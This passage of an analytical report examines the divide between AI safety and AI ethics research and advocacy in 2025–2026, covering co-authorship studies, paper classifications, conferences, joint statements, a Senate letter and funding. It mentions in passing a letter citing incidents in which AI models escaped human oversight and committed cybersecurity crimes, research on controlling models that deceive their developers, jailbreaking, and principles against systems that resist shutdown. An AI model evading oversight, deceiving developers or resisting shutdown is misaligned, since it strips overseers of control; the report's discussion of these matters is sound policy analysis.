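The figure of 88.1 per cent is weak evidence of a fragile bridge between hostile camps, because shuffling the "safety" and "ethics" labels gives 86.4 per cent. The difference of 1.7 points is statistically significant by the usual test but very small. A few prolific people would connect almost any two groups drawn at random from this network, much as most air journeys between small towns go through a few large airports.

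After Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1 per cent of the remaining authors carried none of the chains. They offer this as proof of fragility, but the figure also fell to zero in both random versions of the network. The comparison with rewired links does show that the real network is more concentrated than it has to be, but that is a finding about how AI researchers collaborate in general.

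People in the two fields mostly write with colleagues in their own, and they are somewhat further apart than chance would predict, but this doesn't establish a schism. The study also measures only co-authorship, and an ethics researcher may read and use a safety paper without ever meeting the people who wrote it.

### What the two fields write about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the papers themselves. They gathered 3,555 papers up to 9 July 2025, with 1,775 from FAccT and AIES and 1,780 from AI safety. Unlike Roytburg and Miller, they included preprints.

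A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engages with the other field's positions and one for how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high, and the two scores together put the paper in one of the four modes of engagement. The model classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged. The other 163 were 72 cases of compartmentalized coexistence, 59 of critical bridging and 32 of radical confrontation. As a check, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, and at first their scores matched the model's only modestly. Where their scores differed from the model's, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if convinced, so the higher final agreement is not a fully independent check.

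Many of the disengaged papers may have had no reason to mention the other field, so the differences between the two fields are more informative than the 95.4 per cent. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field (1.48 per cent against 0.34), while safety papers were more likely to bridge the two (2.14 per cent against 1.19). Three quarters of the ethics papers never referred to the other field, compared with 60 per cent of the safety papers. The hostility in Bender and Hanna's podcast therefore also appears in the ethics literature, but only rarely.

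The two fields overlap mostly in the topics they study, with less exchange between them. Both study how to explain what a model does, but ethics researchers ask whether someone refused a loan could use the explanation, while safety researchers ask whether engineers could use it to monitor and control the model. Both also worry about how systems handle data unlike their training data. Safety researchers measure how much worse a system performs, and ethics researchers measure whether it becomes less fair. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also list poor data records, weak governance and malicious use among the shared concerns, and find that ethics researchers now study jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules), which was once a safety topic.

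They call the study of human values and preferences perhaps the most striking overlap. About 31 per cent of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of the disengaged ones. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with making models robust against attack, while a fifth of the disengaged papers do. The fields overlap much more in philosophy and governance than in engineering.

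Papers that engage with the other field mention discrimination as a risk more often than papers that don't (42 to 50 per cent, against 35), but they less often work on methods for reducing it (18 to 25 per cent, against 30). The individual differences are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, though they suggest that it is easier to mention the other field's problem than to work on it.

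Scepticism about testing is common to both fields. About three quarters of the engaged papers from each field discuss whether AI evaluations justify the claims based on them. Hanna's objection to SWE-bench, that a high score does not establish real ability, would not be controversial among the safety researchers in this sample.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the wording of the two fields' papers by year of publication, using software that converts each text into numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. They report the overlap across the whole period but no trend, so their results don't establish that the fields were converging. Even a clear rise in similarity might not mean that the fields' ideas were growing closer, because researchers in both now use the same AI tools to write and edit, which may make their abstracts sound alike.

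Neither study can show an effect of the backlash. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh stopped collecting papers two weeks before the Trump administration published its Action Plan. Roytburg and Miller had no 2025 papers from NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, because the official collections did not yet include them. They also pooled all six years into one network, so homophily in 2024 can't be compared with homophily in 2025.

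### A later count

The most recent measurement, from November 2026, covers all of 2025. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) worked with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society to analyse 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Silva also collected papers from 2026 but excluded them because several conferences had not yet published their proceedings.

Silva defined safety more narrowly than Roytburg and Miller did, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put the robustness of ordinary software in a separate category. A language model classified the papers using their titles and abstracts. A second model from another company classified a sample of them, and a human reader reviewed all 131 disagreements, agreeing with the first model in 96.

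Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of all papers the conferences accepted, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. Ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent throughout, and safety overtook them in 2025, when there were 1,213 ethics papers. The timing suggests that the backlash, in which officials attacked fairness and kept security, did not cause safety's rise, because the fastest proportional growth came earlier, from 160 papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Ethics papers also did not become rarer in 2025. Safety's lead depends on the narrow definition. Under Roytburg and Miller's broader one, the two fields were about the same size over the whole period.

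Safety research grew enormously, but the share of it that dealt with harm to people barely changed. In 2020–22, 10.6 per cent of safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 11.3 per cent in 2023–25. The figure for ethics papers was 77.8 per cent over the whole period. The two fields' methods also remained different. About 1 per cent of safety papers drew on studies of people, against about 10 per cent of ethics papers, and nearly all safety papers relied on automatic scoring. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at FAccT, AIES or a third, smaller ethics conference. If safety researchers had been moving towards AI ethics, at least one of these figures should have changed or been higher.

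Silva's main subject is race. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. If safety researchers had named Black communities as often as ethics researchers did, about 40 safety papers would have done so. Silva acknowledges that this result follows partly from the definitions, because a paper on social bias in a language model counted as ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a safety problem. Silva therefore also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focused on race, in either field, and found that only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Several of the others studied safety measures and found that filters meant to remove toxic language harmed speakers of African American English, but presented this as an ethics problem.

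Following the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the West takes a wealthy white man as its model of the human, Silva concludes that AI safety means to protect this figure, and connects the field's origins to eugenics. This interpretation goes further than the counts, since a word missing from an abstract cannot establish a motive. Silva's figures also cast some doubt on the idea that safety researchers ignore racism because they are busy with catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. Nearly three quarters dealt with interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Much of the research on catastrophe appears outside conferences, where this method would miss it, but at the conferences neither field's gravest concerns take up much of the safety programme.

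Some safety research had broadened before the backlash. Bo and colleagues report that the field took up governance and system safety in response to critics who thought it too technical. System safety is an engineering approach that looks for the causes of accidents in organisations as well as machines. The examples they cite date from 2022 to 2024, so the change was not a response to Vance or Trump.

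### Meeting in person

Researchers can cooperate without writing a conference paper together, and the main organisation for this is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). According to Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*, it was founded in 2024 and its president is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Its first conference took place at the OECD in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, according to ICT4Peace, a foundation that took part. The conference ended four days before Vance spoke in the same city, so the association cannot have been a response to the backlash.

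The second conference was in Paris from 24 to 26 February 2026. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries came, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. People from DFKI, a German AI research centre, ran a workshop on how disciplines could work together. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel on human values. Its speakers included people from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which rates countries on AI and democratic values, and from the human rights group WITNESS. Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference* emphasises calls for international "red lines" to keep AI development consistent with human rights and safety.

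People from both fields were still willing to attend the same event a year into the backlash, though attending together does not mean they worked together. Roytburg and Miller, whose study appeared in the conference's proceedings, praise the association but point out that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

A smaller meeting the day after the conference, a workshop called Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety, was closer to joint research (Pivato 2026, *Call for participation*). Social choice is the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, as an election does. An AI developer faces the same problem when the people who rate a model's answers disagree about which is better. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields meet most directly over questions like this one, about whose values a model should follow. But the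 workshop lasted one morning, and the organisers described it as the second part of a European series, so it continued something already under way.

### The International AI Safety Report

The most prominent joint project is a regular review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The countries that met at the 2023 summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and was written before the backlash. Its contributors included several people well known in AI ethics, among them Emma Strubell, whose estimate of carbon emissions Bender and colleagues had cited in *Stochastic Parrots*, and Deborah Raji, who audits AI systems. Raji worked on this AI safety report even though a 2022 paper by her and others had argued that fears of losing control assume a competence that AI systems in use often lack. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give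 that paper as an example of radical confrontation.

Roytburg and Miller complain that such reports largely neglect bias and fairness. This overstates the neglect in the 2025 edition, which has a separate section on bias among the ways AI can malfunction. Their complaint may apply more to the next edition.

PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced the second edition on 3 February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on the work of over 100 experts, with advisers nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The experts had full discretion over the content, so a government could not simply strike out a subject as NIST had done. The authors again included people from AI ethics, such as Kasirzadeh and Shalaleh Rismani. Rismani had co-written a classification of the social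 harms of algorithms for AIES. Raji and Strubell were no longer listed, but new editions often have new authors, and nothing suggests that politics was the reason.

CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* describes the new edition as covering the "emerging risks" of general-purpose AI. That scope seems to leave little room for discriminatory hiring programs, which are often specialised tools and cause a harm that is not new. The edition does discuss inequality, but Computer Weekly reports that it does so in terms of how income is divided between workers and the owners of capital.

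The 2026 edition includes discrimination in its evidence on companies' safety frameworks, which set out the dangers that would make AI developers add safeguards or stop. According to Silva's account of that evidence, most frameworks have no trigger for discrimination, and none of the usual thresholds would make a company act if its model performed much worse for Black users in housing or employment. The exceptions are NVIDIA, whose framework sends cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an AI ethics committee for review, and Cohere, whose framework covers discriminatory results from ordinary use.

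## What each side's demands say about the other's concerns

Most AI companies' safety frameworks would not require a company to act if its model discriminated. Campaigners who distrust those companies have often left discrimination out of their own demands too. On the equity side, more than 90 groups launched a programme in 2025 that leaves out catastrophe. Demands are a harder test of unity than the letters against pre-emption, because two groups can oppose the same bill for unrelated reasons, but people who write a programme have to decide whether to include a problem that mainly worries somebody else.

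### From one demand to 33

The only demand in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, is a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A short preamble lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and possible extinction, but does not include discrimination.

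A statement with one demand is unlikely to include a list of harms, and people signed this one for different reasons. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, said that AI could help to "tackle inequality" but that the pursuit of superintelligence threatened "the very foundations of our common humanity" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Of the 71,390 signatures, 5,000 came through a petition by Ekō, a campaign group that had joined the equity side's programme three months earlier.

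The Future of Life Institute's next text, the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), was much broader, with 33 principles under five headings. One repeats the October demand almost word for word. Nearby principles would also be familiar to anyone in AI safety. They require powerful systems to have an off-switch and prohibit designing any system that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.

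Most of the other principles concern more immediate harms. Companies could not exploit children's emotional attachment to a chatbot, and they would have to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, as drug companies test drugs. People could see, correct and delete their personal data, even in training sets. Developers and deployers would be liable for defects, and executives could face criminal penalties if their systems caused catastrophic harm.

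The declaration covers most of what DAIR criticized the institute's pause letter for omitting in 2023. It has a section on concentrated power, a rule that companies must label AI-generated content, and rights over training data. It is vaguer on workers, with only a promise that people will share the benefits of AI broadly and have a democratic say in how it transforms work.

But no principle mentions discrimination, bias or unequal treatment. The nearest one protects "individual liberty, freedom of speech, religious practice, or association", and the preamble mentions civil liberties. Civil liberties protect people from interference, such as police using face recognition to identify everyone at a demonstration, while civil rights protect them from unequal treatment. If a landlord's software turns away qualified Black tenants, they have been treated unequally but have not lost any freedom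 of speech or association.

Some of the principles would still help rejected applicants. The principle on failure transparency would let them find out why the software rejected them and who was responsible, and another would prevent the landlord from escaping liability by blaming the program. But both principles apply only after somebody has established that a harm took place. Developers are liable for "defects", and a court might well decide that a program that predicts unpaid rent accurately on average is not defective, even if most of its mistakes are about Black applicants. Laws against discrimination exist largely to settle that question, and the declaration doesn't replace them.

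The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the technology arm of the largest American union federation, noticed at least part of the gap. It endorsed the "spirit" of the principles but added its own statement, warning of "dangerous, discriminatory and anti-worker outcomes" and listing eight policies, the last of which begins with protecting workers' civil rights. It also refused to concede that AI adoption is inevitable and insisted that the technology has limitations, positions close to Bender and Hanna's.

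### Who wrote the declaration and who signed it

The declaration took shape at several in-person workshops before a larger meeting in New Orleans ratified it, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). About 90 people attended the meeting in late January 2026, and nobody knew who else was coming until they entered the room. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting next to trade unionists. Max Tegmark had invited the participants who spoke to Nguyen. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend but helped with the drafting.

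The organisers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Nguyen that corporate interests had always ended up dominating other events. The exclusion partly answers the charge that talk of extinction serves the companies, though Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, later signed. The backlash also gave the institute good reason to look for allies outside its own field. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, told Nguyen that the US government was the only body that could have restrained the companies, and that it now backed them. White House figures had also attacked the institute for "doomerism", as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn noted.

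The guest list included some people who work on discrimination. The Future of Life Institute's page for the meeting has biographies of the American Civil Liberties Union's head of analytics, who oversees its technical work on algorithmic justice, and the research director of Black in AI Safety and Ethics. It also lists Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, the progressive who had urged the left to get its story straight on AI. Others listed include Joe Allen of Bannon's *War Room*, two people from the conservative Heritage Foundation, and staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for AI Safety.

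Nobody outside the room knows whether any of them proposed a principle on discrimination, because the meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Nguyen reports that even the least popular principle in the declaration won the approval of 94 per cent of those present, which in a room of 90 means five or six dissenters at most. If the organisers dropped whatever fell well short of this, a dozen conservatives could have blocked a principle on racial bias, and progressives could have blocked others in the same way.

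Javorsky kept hearing from participants that unless they got AI right they would not have "the luxury of debating all of those other issues", by which they presumably meant abortion or immigration. But Margaret Mitchell had said in 2023 that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have. For someone whom a hiring program has rejected because of her race, discrimination is itself an AI problem and cannot wait until the other AI problems are solved.

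By spring 2026 the institute counted 908 individual signatories and 313 organisations. The number of organisations is less impressive than it looks, since the list includes many tiny businesses and repeats several names. Ten of the groups are also on the list of the equity side's 2025 coalition, including the American Federation of Teachers, Public Citizen, TechEquity, the Tech Justice Law Project and AI for the People, which works on racial justice in technology. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and now runs the Signal Foundation, signed as an individual.

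DAIR, Data & Society, EPIC, the NAACP, the Leadership Conference and the AI Now Institute are not listed among the organisations that signed the declaration. A missing signature does not necessarily mean a group refused, since it may have been short of staff, needed its board's approval or never received a request. It is slightly stronger evidence here than on a letter to Congress, because any organisation could endorse the declaration through a form on the website, and signatories could add their own reservations, as the AFL-CIO Tech Institute did. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the Heritage Foundation are also missing from the list, so the absences are not limited to one side.

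### The People's AI Action Plan

The AI Now Institute announced the People's AI Action Plan in July 2025, days before Trump published his own plan. More than 90 organisations joined at the launch, including DAIR, Data & Society, EPIC, the Algorithmic Justice League, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Trade unions, climate campaigners and consumer groups also joined. The coalition later grew to more than 130 members, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *People's AI Action Plan* (2025).

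The coalition wanted stable jobs, clean air and water, safe online spaces for children, affordable energy and relief from technology monopolies. It objected to the use of AI in immigration and policing, "where people's rights are routinely violated", and thought the teachers, workers and communities affected should decide where AI is used and whether to rule out some AI technologies entirely. An AI safety campaigner could agree that some should be ruled out, for different reasons.

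The launch text does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or extinction. Encode, ARI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety are missing from the launch list, although the first three had signed the letter of 30 June alongside Data & Society weeks earlier. In May, DAIR, Data & Society and EPIC had endorsed a warning about biological weapons in a letter organised by Demand Progress. The absence of that warning from a programme they wrote with their own allies suggests that it came from Demand Progress and that the equity groups tolerated it more than they wanted it.

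The words "discrimination" and "bias" do not appear in the launch text either. It refers to "freedom and equality" and leaves the detailed policies to the members' own work. So a missing word is poor evidence of what a coalition cares about, which should count in the Pro-Human declaration's favour. But a coalition that includes the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights clearly opposes discrimination, whereas Steve Bannon and Public Citizen are committed only to what is in the document they both signed.

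### The Senate letter of September 2026

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of both parties in the Senate. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, they argued that the most advanced AI systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They cited recent whistleblowers' accounts and incidents that summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight and committed what the signatories called cybersecurity crimes.

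They demanded that the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards for advanced AI. They also demanded that independent auditors evaluate models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally, and that Congress set minimum rules while leaving states free to add stricter ones.

Encode, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Future of Life Institute signed. Organisations closer to AI safety research that had not signed the letters of 2025 also signed, including FAR.AI, a research non-profit, and the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund. The head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute signed in his own name. Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Issue One, Common Sense Media, Public Knowledge and Public Citizen, which work mostly on consumer protection, honest government or children's media, signed as well. The Institute for Family Studies represented social conservatives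 among the signatories.

Five of these groups had ties to the People's AI Action Plan, whose launch text did not mention catastrophe. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the Tech Oversight Project had joined it, as had sister organisations of Demand Progress Action and Economic Security Project Action. Fourteen months after the launch, all five endorsed the phrase "plausibly existential", which was a large step for them. None of the five works mainly on discrimination, but their endorsement shows that joining the equity side's coalition did not commit an organisation to the view that existential risk is made up.

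No civil rights organisation or AI ethics institute signed. Data & Society and the AI Now Institute didn't sign either, though both had signed Demand Progress's June 2026 letter against the draft Great American AI Act. Their absence is particularly hard to interpret because this letter had no open sign-up form and covered a subject on which most civil rights groups claim no expertise.

Published criticism of the safety side offers some possible reasons. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decisions, objects that longtermists give more weight to the probability of extinction than to building a hospital. Its *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) also criticises treating superintelligence as inevitable. Neither objection applies to the September letter, whose signatories argued from that summer's events and wanted Congress to intervene. A group that agreed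 with Maréchal that existential risk is "made up" could not have signed, but a group with milder doubts might have accepted the word "plausibly".

The third demand would help civil rights groups a good deal. The signatories did not limit it to laws about advanced models, so it would also protect state rules on face recognition or tenant screening, which do nothing about catastrophe. The letter names none of these rules. Supporters of pre-emption had proposed giving up state laws in return for federal standards, but the signatories refused to offer such a bargain.

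Near the end of the letter, the signatories acknowledged that other measures also deserved attention, "from whistleblower protections to additional child chatbot safety requirements". This is the only place in the letter where they listed subjects beyond their own. They mentioned child safety again but not bias testing, which would have fitted there, though they had no obligation to include it.

Two months earlier, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) and other groups had written to the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. They wanted civil rights protections to be "the foundation of any comprehensive artificial intelligence (AI) legislation", beginning with mandatory bias testing. The September signatories called their own standards "a necessary foundation", though only for a framework on frontier risks. So both campaigns wanted compulsory tests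 that companies could not design to suit themselves. One testing law could cover both a model's help with weapons and its treatment of Black applicants. But they asked separately, with the civil rights groups writing to Democrats and the safety groups to both parties.

### Support for state laws

State laws are a more practical test, because a group can testify for a bill, help draft it or pay for advertisements. The evidence is thinner and concerns advocacy groups, not researchers.

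The Future of Life Institute praised two California laws in its autumn 2025 newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and hoped the rest of the country would follow. SB 53 requires the companies building the most advanced models to be open about their safety protocols, protects whistleblowers and sets up a system for reporting critical incidents. SB 243 requires chatbot companies to guard against suicide and to remind children that the chatbot isn't real. Like the declaration, the laws the institute chose address catastrophe and children but not discrimination.

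Encode and the Secure AI Project, both safety-side groups, sponsored SB 53 with the campaigning arm of Economic Security California, which was a member of the People's AI Action Plan. That arm had also co-sponsored SB 1047, the bill that Hanna accused of crowding out policy on discrimination. Economic Security California campaigns on incomes and corporate power and isn't a civil rights organisation, but the sponsorships show that at least one member of the equity side's coalition thought a frontier-safety law was worth two years of lobbying.

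Colorado's AI Act would be the best test of whether safety groups support ethics concerns, because it did a lot about biased hiring software but did not cover weapons or loss of control. Encode and ARI defended it indirectly when they opposed the moratorium. But defending a state's power to enforce a law is not the same as supporting the law, and doing so required little sacrifice, because the same letters protected the frontier-safety laws they hoped to pass. When Colorado replaced the act in 2026, EPIC protested, but the joint letters did not oblige safety groups to do the same.

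Civil rights groups have protected frontier-safety laws in the same indirect way. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Threaten Worker Safety* (2026) reports that Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference cited polls on privacy, jobs and democracy at a Washington panel in April 2026 to argue that the public wanted regulation. The other speakers warned that a federal standard could become a ceiling on what states may do. A ceiling would threaten the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as well as rules on hiring, so opposing it helps both causes. Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge spoke on the same panel and signed the September letter with the safety groups five months later. Any single organisation that links the two camps is more likely to be a consumer group like his than a member of either.

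### Why the gaps?

On 27 March 2026, the same month as the declaration, The Elders, a group of former statesmen founded by Nelson Mandela, published a statement with a number of AI experts. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed both. Other signatories of the Elders' statement included Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute; Cynthia Dwork, who helped found the mathematical study of fairness; and Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under Biden.

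The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) says that AI enables "mass surveillance, discrimination and the erosion of civil liberties", and that its biological, chemical and nuclear risks "could be catastrophic". It also has a section on data centres' use of water and electricity. Both sides gave something up to sign it. Bengio and Russell accepted a text that does not mention loss of control, the danger they are best known for warning about. Crawford and Nelson accepted that AI capability "accelerates exponentially", a claim that Bender would dispute.

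| Text | Discrimination or bias | Catastrophic risk | Support from the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Not by name; mentions equality | No | No safety group at launch |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No; mentions civil liberties | Loss of control, extinction | 5,000 signatures through Ekō |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Only in the union supplement | Loss of control, weapons | Ten members of the People's AI Action Plan |
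| The Elders, March 2026 | Yes | Weapons | Prominent scholars from both fields |
| Letter to the Senate, September 2026 | No | Loss of control, existential risk | Consumer groups, no civil rights organisation |

Their narrower subjects may well explain why the superintelligence statement and nearly all of the Senate letter leave out the other side's concerns. That explanation does not fit the declaration, which covers friendship, faith communities, legal personhood and the duties of financial advisers. Its drafters could have included a sentence on software that rejects job applicants because of their race.

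The drafters may instead have left out equity language to keep conservative support, and the other omissions fit this explanation. The 33 principles also don't mention the environmental harm from data centres, which the Elders raised, or collective bargaining, which the AFL-CIO Tech Institute raised. American parties reliably disagree about race, climate and trade unions. Populists like Bannon share the declaration's opposition to monopolies and its support for imprisoning executives, though both might look left-wing. Bengio and Russell evidently had no objection to naming discrimination, because they did so 23 days later in a text that didn't need Republican support.

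None of this proves that anyone made a deal. Allen told Nguyen that he was surprised by how quickly the participants agreed, and he gave no hint of a fight over bias. The institute's staff, who wrote the preamble, may not have thought of discrimination, since AI safety's literature hardly mentions race, as Silva found. But that explanation is weaker for a meeting whose guest list included people who work on algorithmic justice.

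The Future of Life Institute polled 1,004 likely voters that February, and its *New Poll* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of Trump voters preferred the declaration's general approach. The choice was rather loaded, because one option combined human control with protection for children, strong privacy rights and accountable companies, while the other offered fast progress with few rules. The institute could have used the poll to find out whether a principle on discrimination would have driven conservatives away, but the published results include no question about discrimination.

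Someone who wants a law passed can defend leaving out unequal treatment. The Senate removed the moratorium only because Republicans rebelled, and a law that lets a tenant find out why software rejected her helps her even if it never mentions race. The objection is that the administration had spent a year calling concern about unequal treatment an ideology. If the broadest coalition in AI politics covers every other kind of harm, politicians may reasonably conclude that addressing this one is optional.

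Neither explanation accounts for why the People's AI Action Plan left out catastrophe. Its subject was as broad as the declaration's, and it had no conservative supporters to lose. More likely, many of its supporters doubted that a catastrophe would happen, or they thought, as Hanna does, that the idea already got too much attention.

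## Who funds the two fields

Hanna's complaint about oxygen is partly about money, since a foundation's grant to one field leaves less for the other. The main funders announced no joint fund after the joint letters of 2025. A few foundations paid groups from both fields, and one safety funder paid for work with unions and religious groups. But most funding for the two fields still came from separate donors with separate aims, and AI safety had far more of it than AI ethics.

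### Money for AI safety

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. It mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety research, security and bringing people into the field, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

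The head of the programme gives two main reasons for the increase: powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and safety organisations should grow now so that they can use money from new donors who may appear later. Neither reason involves Vance or Trump, so the growth is not evidence that the backlash helped AI safety.

Other safety funders are smaller. Britain's AI Security Institute offers up to £200,000 per project for research on topics such as cyberattacks and misuse. It no longer works on bias, so a study of discriminatory hiring software would be unlikely to qualify. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up, named 11 recipients sharing just over $5 million in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. AI companies also pay their own safety teams, but they don't publish the budgets.

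The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, is harder to assign to either field. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that it gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, including two safety grants of roughly $1 million each. It promised at least $1 billion for 2026, to be divided among medicine, jobs, community programmes and "A.I. resilience", which includes safer models and defences against biological threats. It is unclear how much of this will reach safety researchers.

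### Money for AI ethics

AI ethics had no dominant donor. *Closing the Gap*, by the blogger bradleclerc, describes universities, government agencies and progressive foundations each giving modest amounts. Nobody has a reliable total for the US federal share, because a single grant may cover subjects from both fields without being labelled as either. But after NIST told its partners in March 2025 to drop "AI fairness", researchers on bias had good reason to expect less federal funding.

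Foundations continued to make grants. The Ford Foundation's *General Support* lists $1.25 million for DAIR, approved in April 2025, which DAIR can spend on whatever it needs, such as salaries or rent. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic group of eBay's founder, had put together a $30 million portfolio on generative AI, according to the Associated Press' *A civil rights lawyer will lead the billionaire eBay founder's philanthropy* (2026). Its new chief executive, the civil rights lawyer Michele Jawando, planned to keep funding advocates of regulation despite Trump's order against state AI laws.

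The largest commitment came in October 2025, when ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar, Mozilla and Packard, launched Humanity AI. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* put its size at $500 million over five years. Members make some grants themselves, and Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a common fund for others.

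The coalition chose five subjects: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. eWeek's *Humanity AI Pledges $500M to Put People at Center of AI Revolution* describes security as ranging "from automated decision-making to driverless cars", which is closer to ordinary product safety than to AI safety's concern with models escaping human control.

The common fund's first grants, dated 12 May 2026 in Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026), gave 12 organisations $8 million in total. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten at $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, DAIR and TechEquity. The other $3 million is for AI Civics, in which Data & Society and the Digital Public Library of America will hold community meetings about AI in libraries. None of the 12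 works mainly on loss of control or catastrophic misuse. The closest are probably the Partnership on AI, where companies and campaigners do research together, and a Council on Foreign Relations programme. Demand Progress, which organised most of the joint letters, is not among the 12.

Humanity AI offered another $10 million that September. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) limits applicants to education, labour and the arts, which leaves out security, one of the coalition's own subjects. It also excludes research-only projects and gives priority to open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Many safety researchers would hesitate over that priority, because a developer cannot recall such a model after finding it dangerous. But the call welcomes audits and evaluations if the affected communities lead them, so bradleclerc's complaint that Humanity AI isn't buying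 evaluation work is too strong.

The gap is clearest for individual organisations. The table lists grants from 2025 and 2026 to three recipients in Coefficient Giving's safety portfolio and to three ethics institutes. Resolution is a new alignment research organisation, Redwood Research studies how to control models that may be deceiving their developers, and Epoch AI tracks the progress of AI. The MacArthur grants come from the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*.

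| Recipient | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Coefficient Giving | $160 million |
| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving | Over $70 million for two years |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $68 million for three years |
| AI Now Institute | MacArthur; Humanity AI | $2 million; $500,000 |
| DAIR | Ford; Humanity AI | $1.25 million; $500,000 |
| Data & Society | MacArthur; Humanity AI | $500,000; lead role in the $3 million AI Civics project |

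bradleclerc calls Humanity AI's $500 million about four times Coefficient Giving's yearly spending on safety. That compares five years of one with a single year of the other. Spread evenly, Humanity AI's pledge comes to $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. Other foundations also support ethics work, and some of Coefficient Giving's commitments will pay for later years, so the true ratio is less extreme. It still runs heavily in favour of safety.

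### One funder, one fund, one project

The two fields can share funding in three ways, each involving a different amount of contact between them. A funder can pay groups in both fields, which may never meet. Several funders can set up a fund for both fields, so that the same staff have to weigh a bias audit against a study of deceptive models. Or a funder can require groups from the two fields to work together as a condition of a grant.

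Some funders fund both fields. The Packard Foundation, a founding member of Humanity AI, also supports the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists from different countries discuss how to reduce AI's dangers. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The second grant came from the foundation's programme on "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", the kind of budget a civil rights group might apply to.

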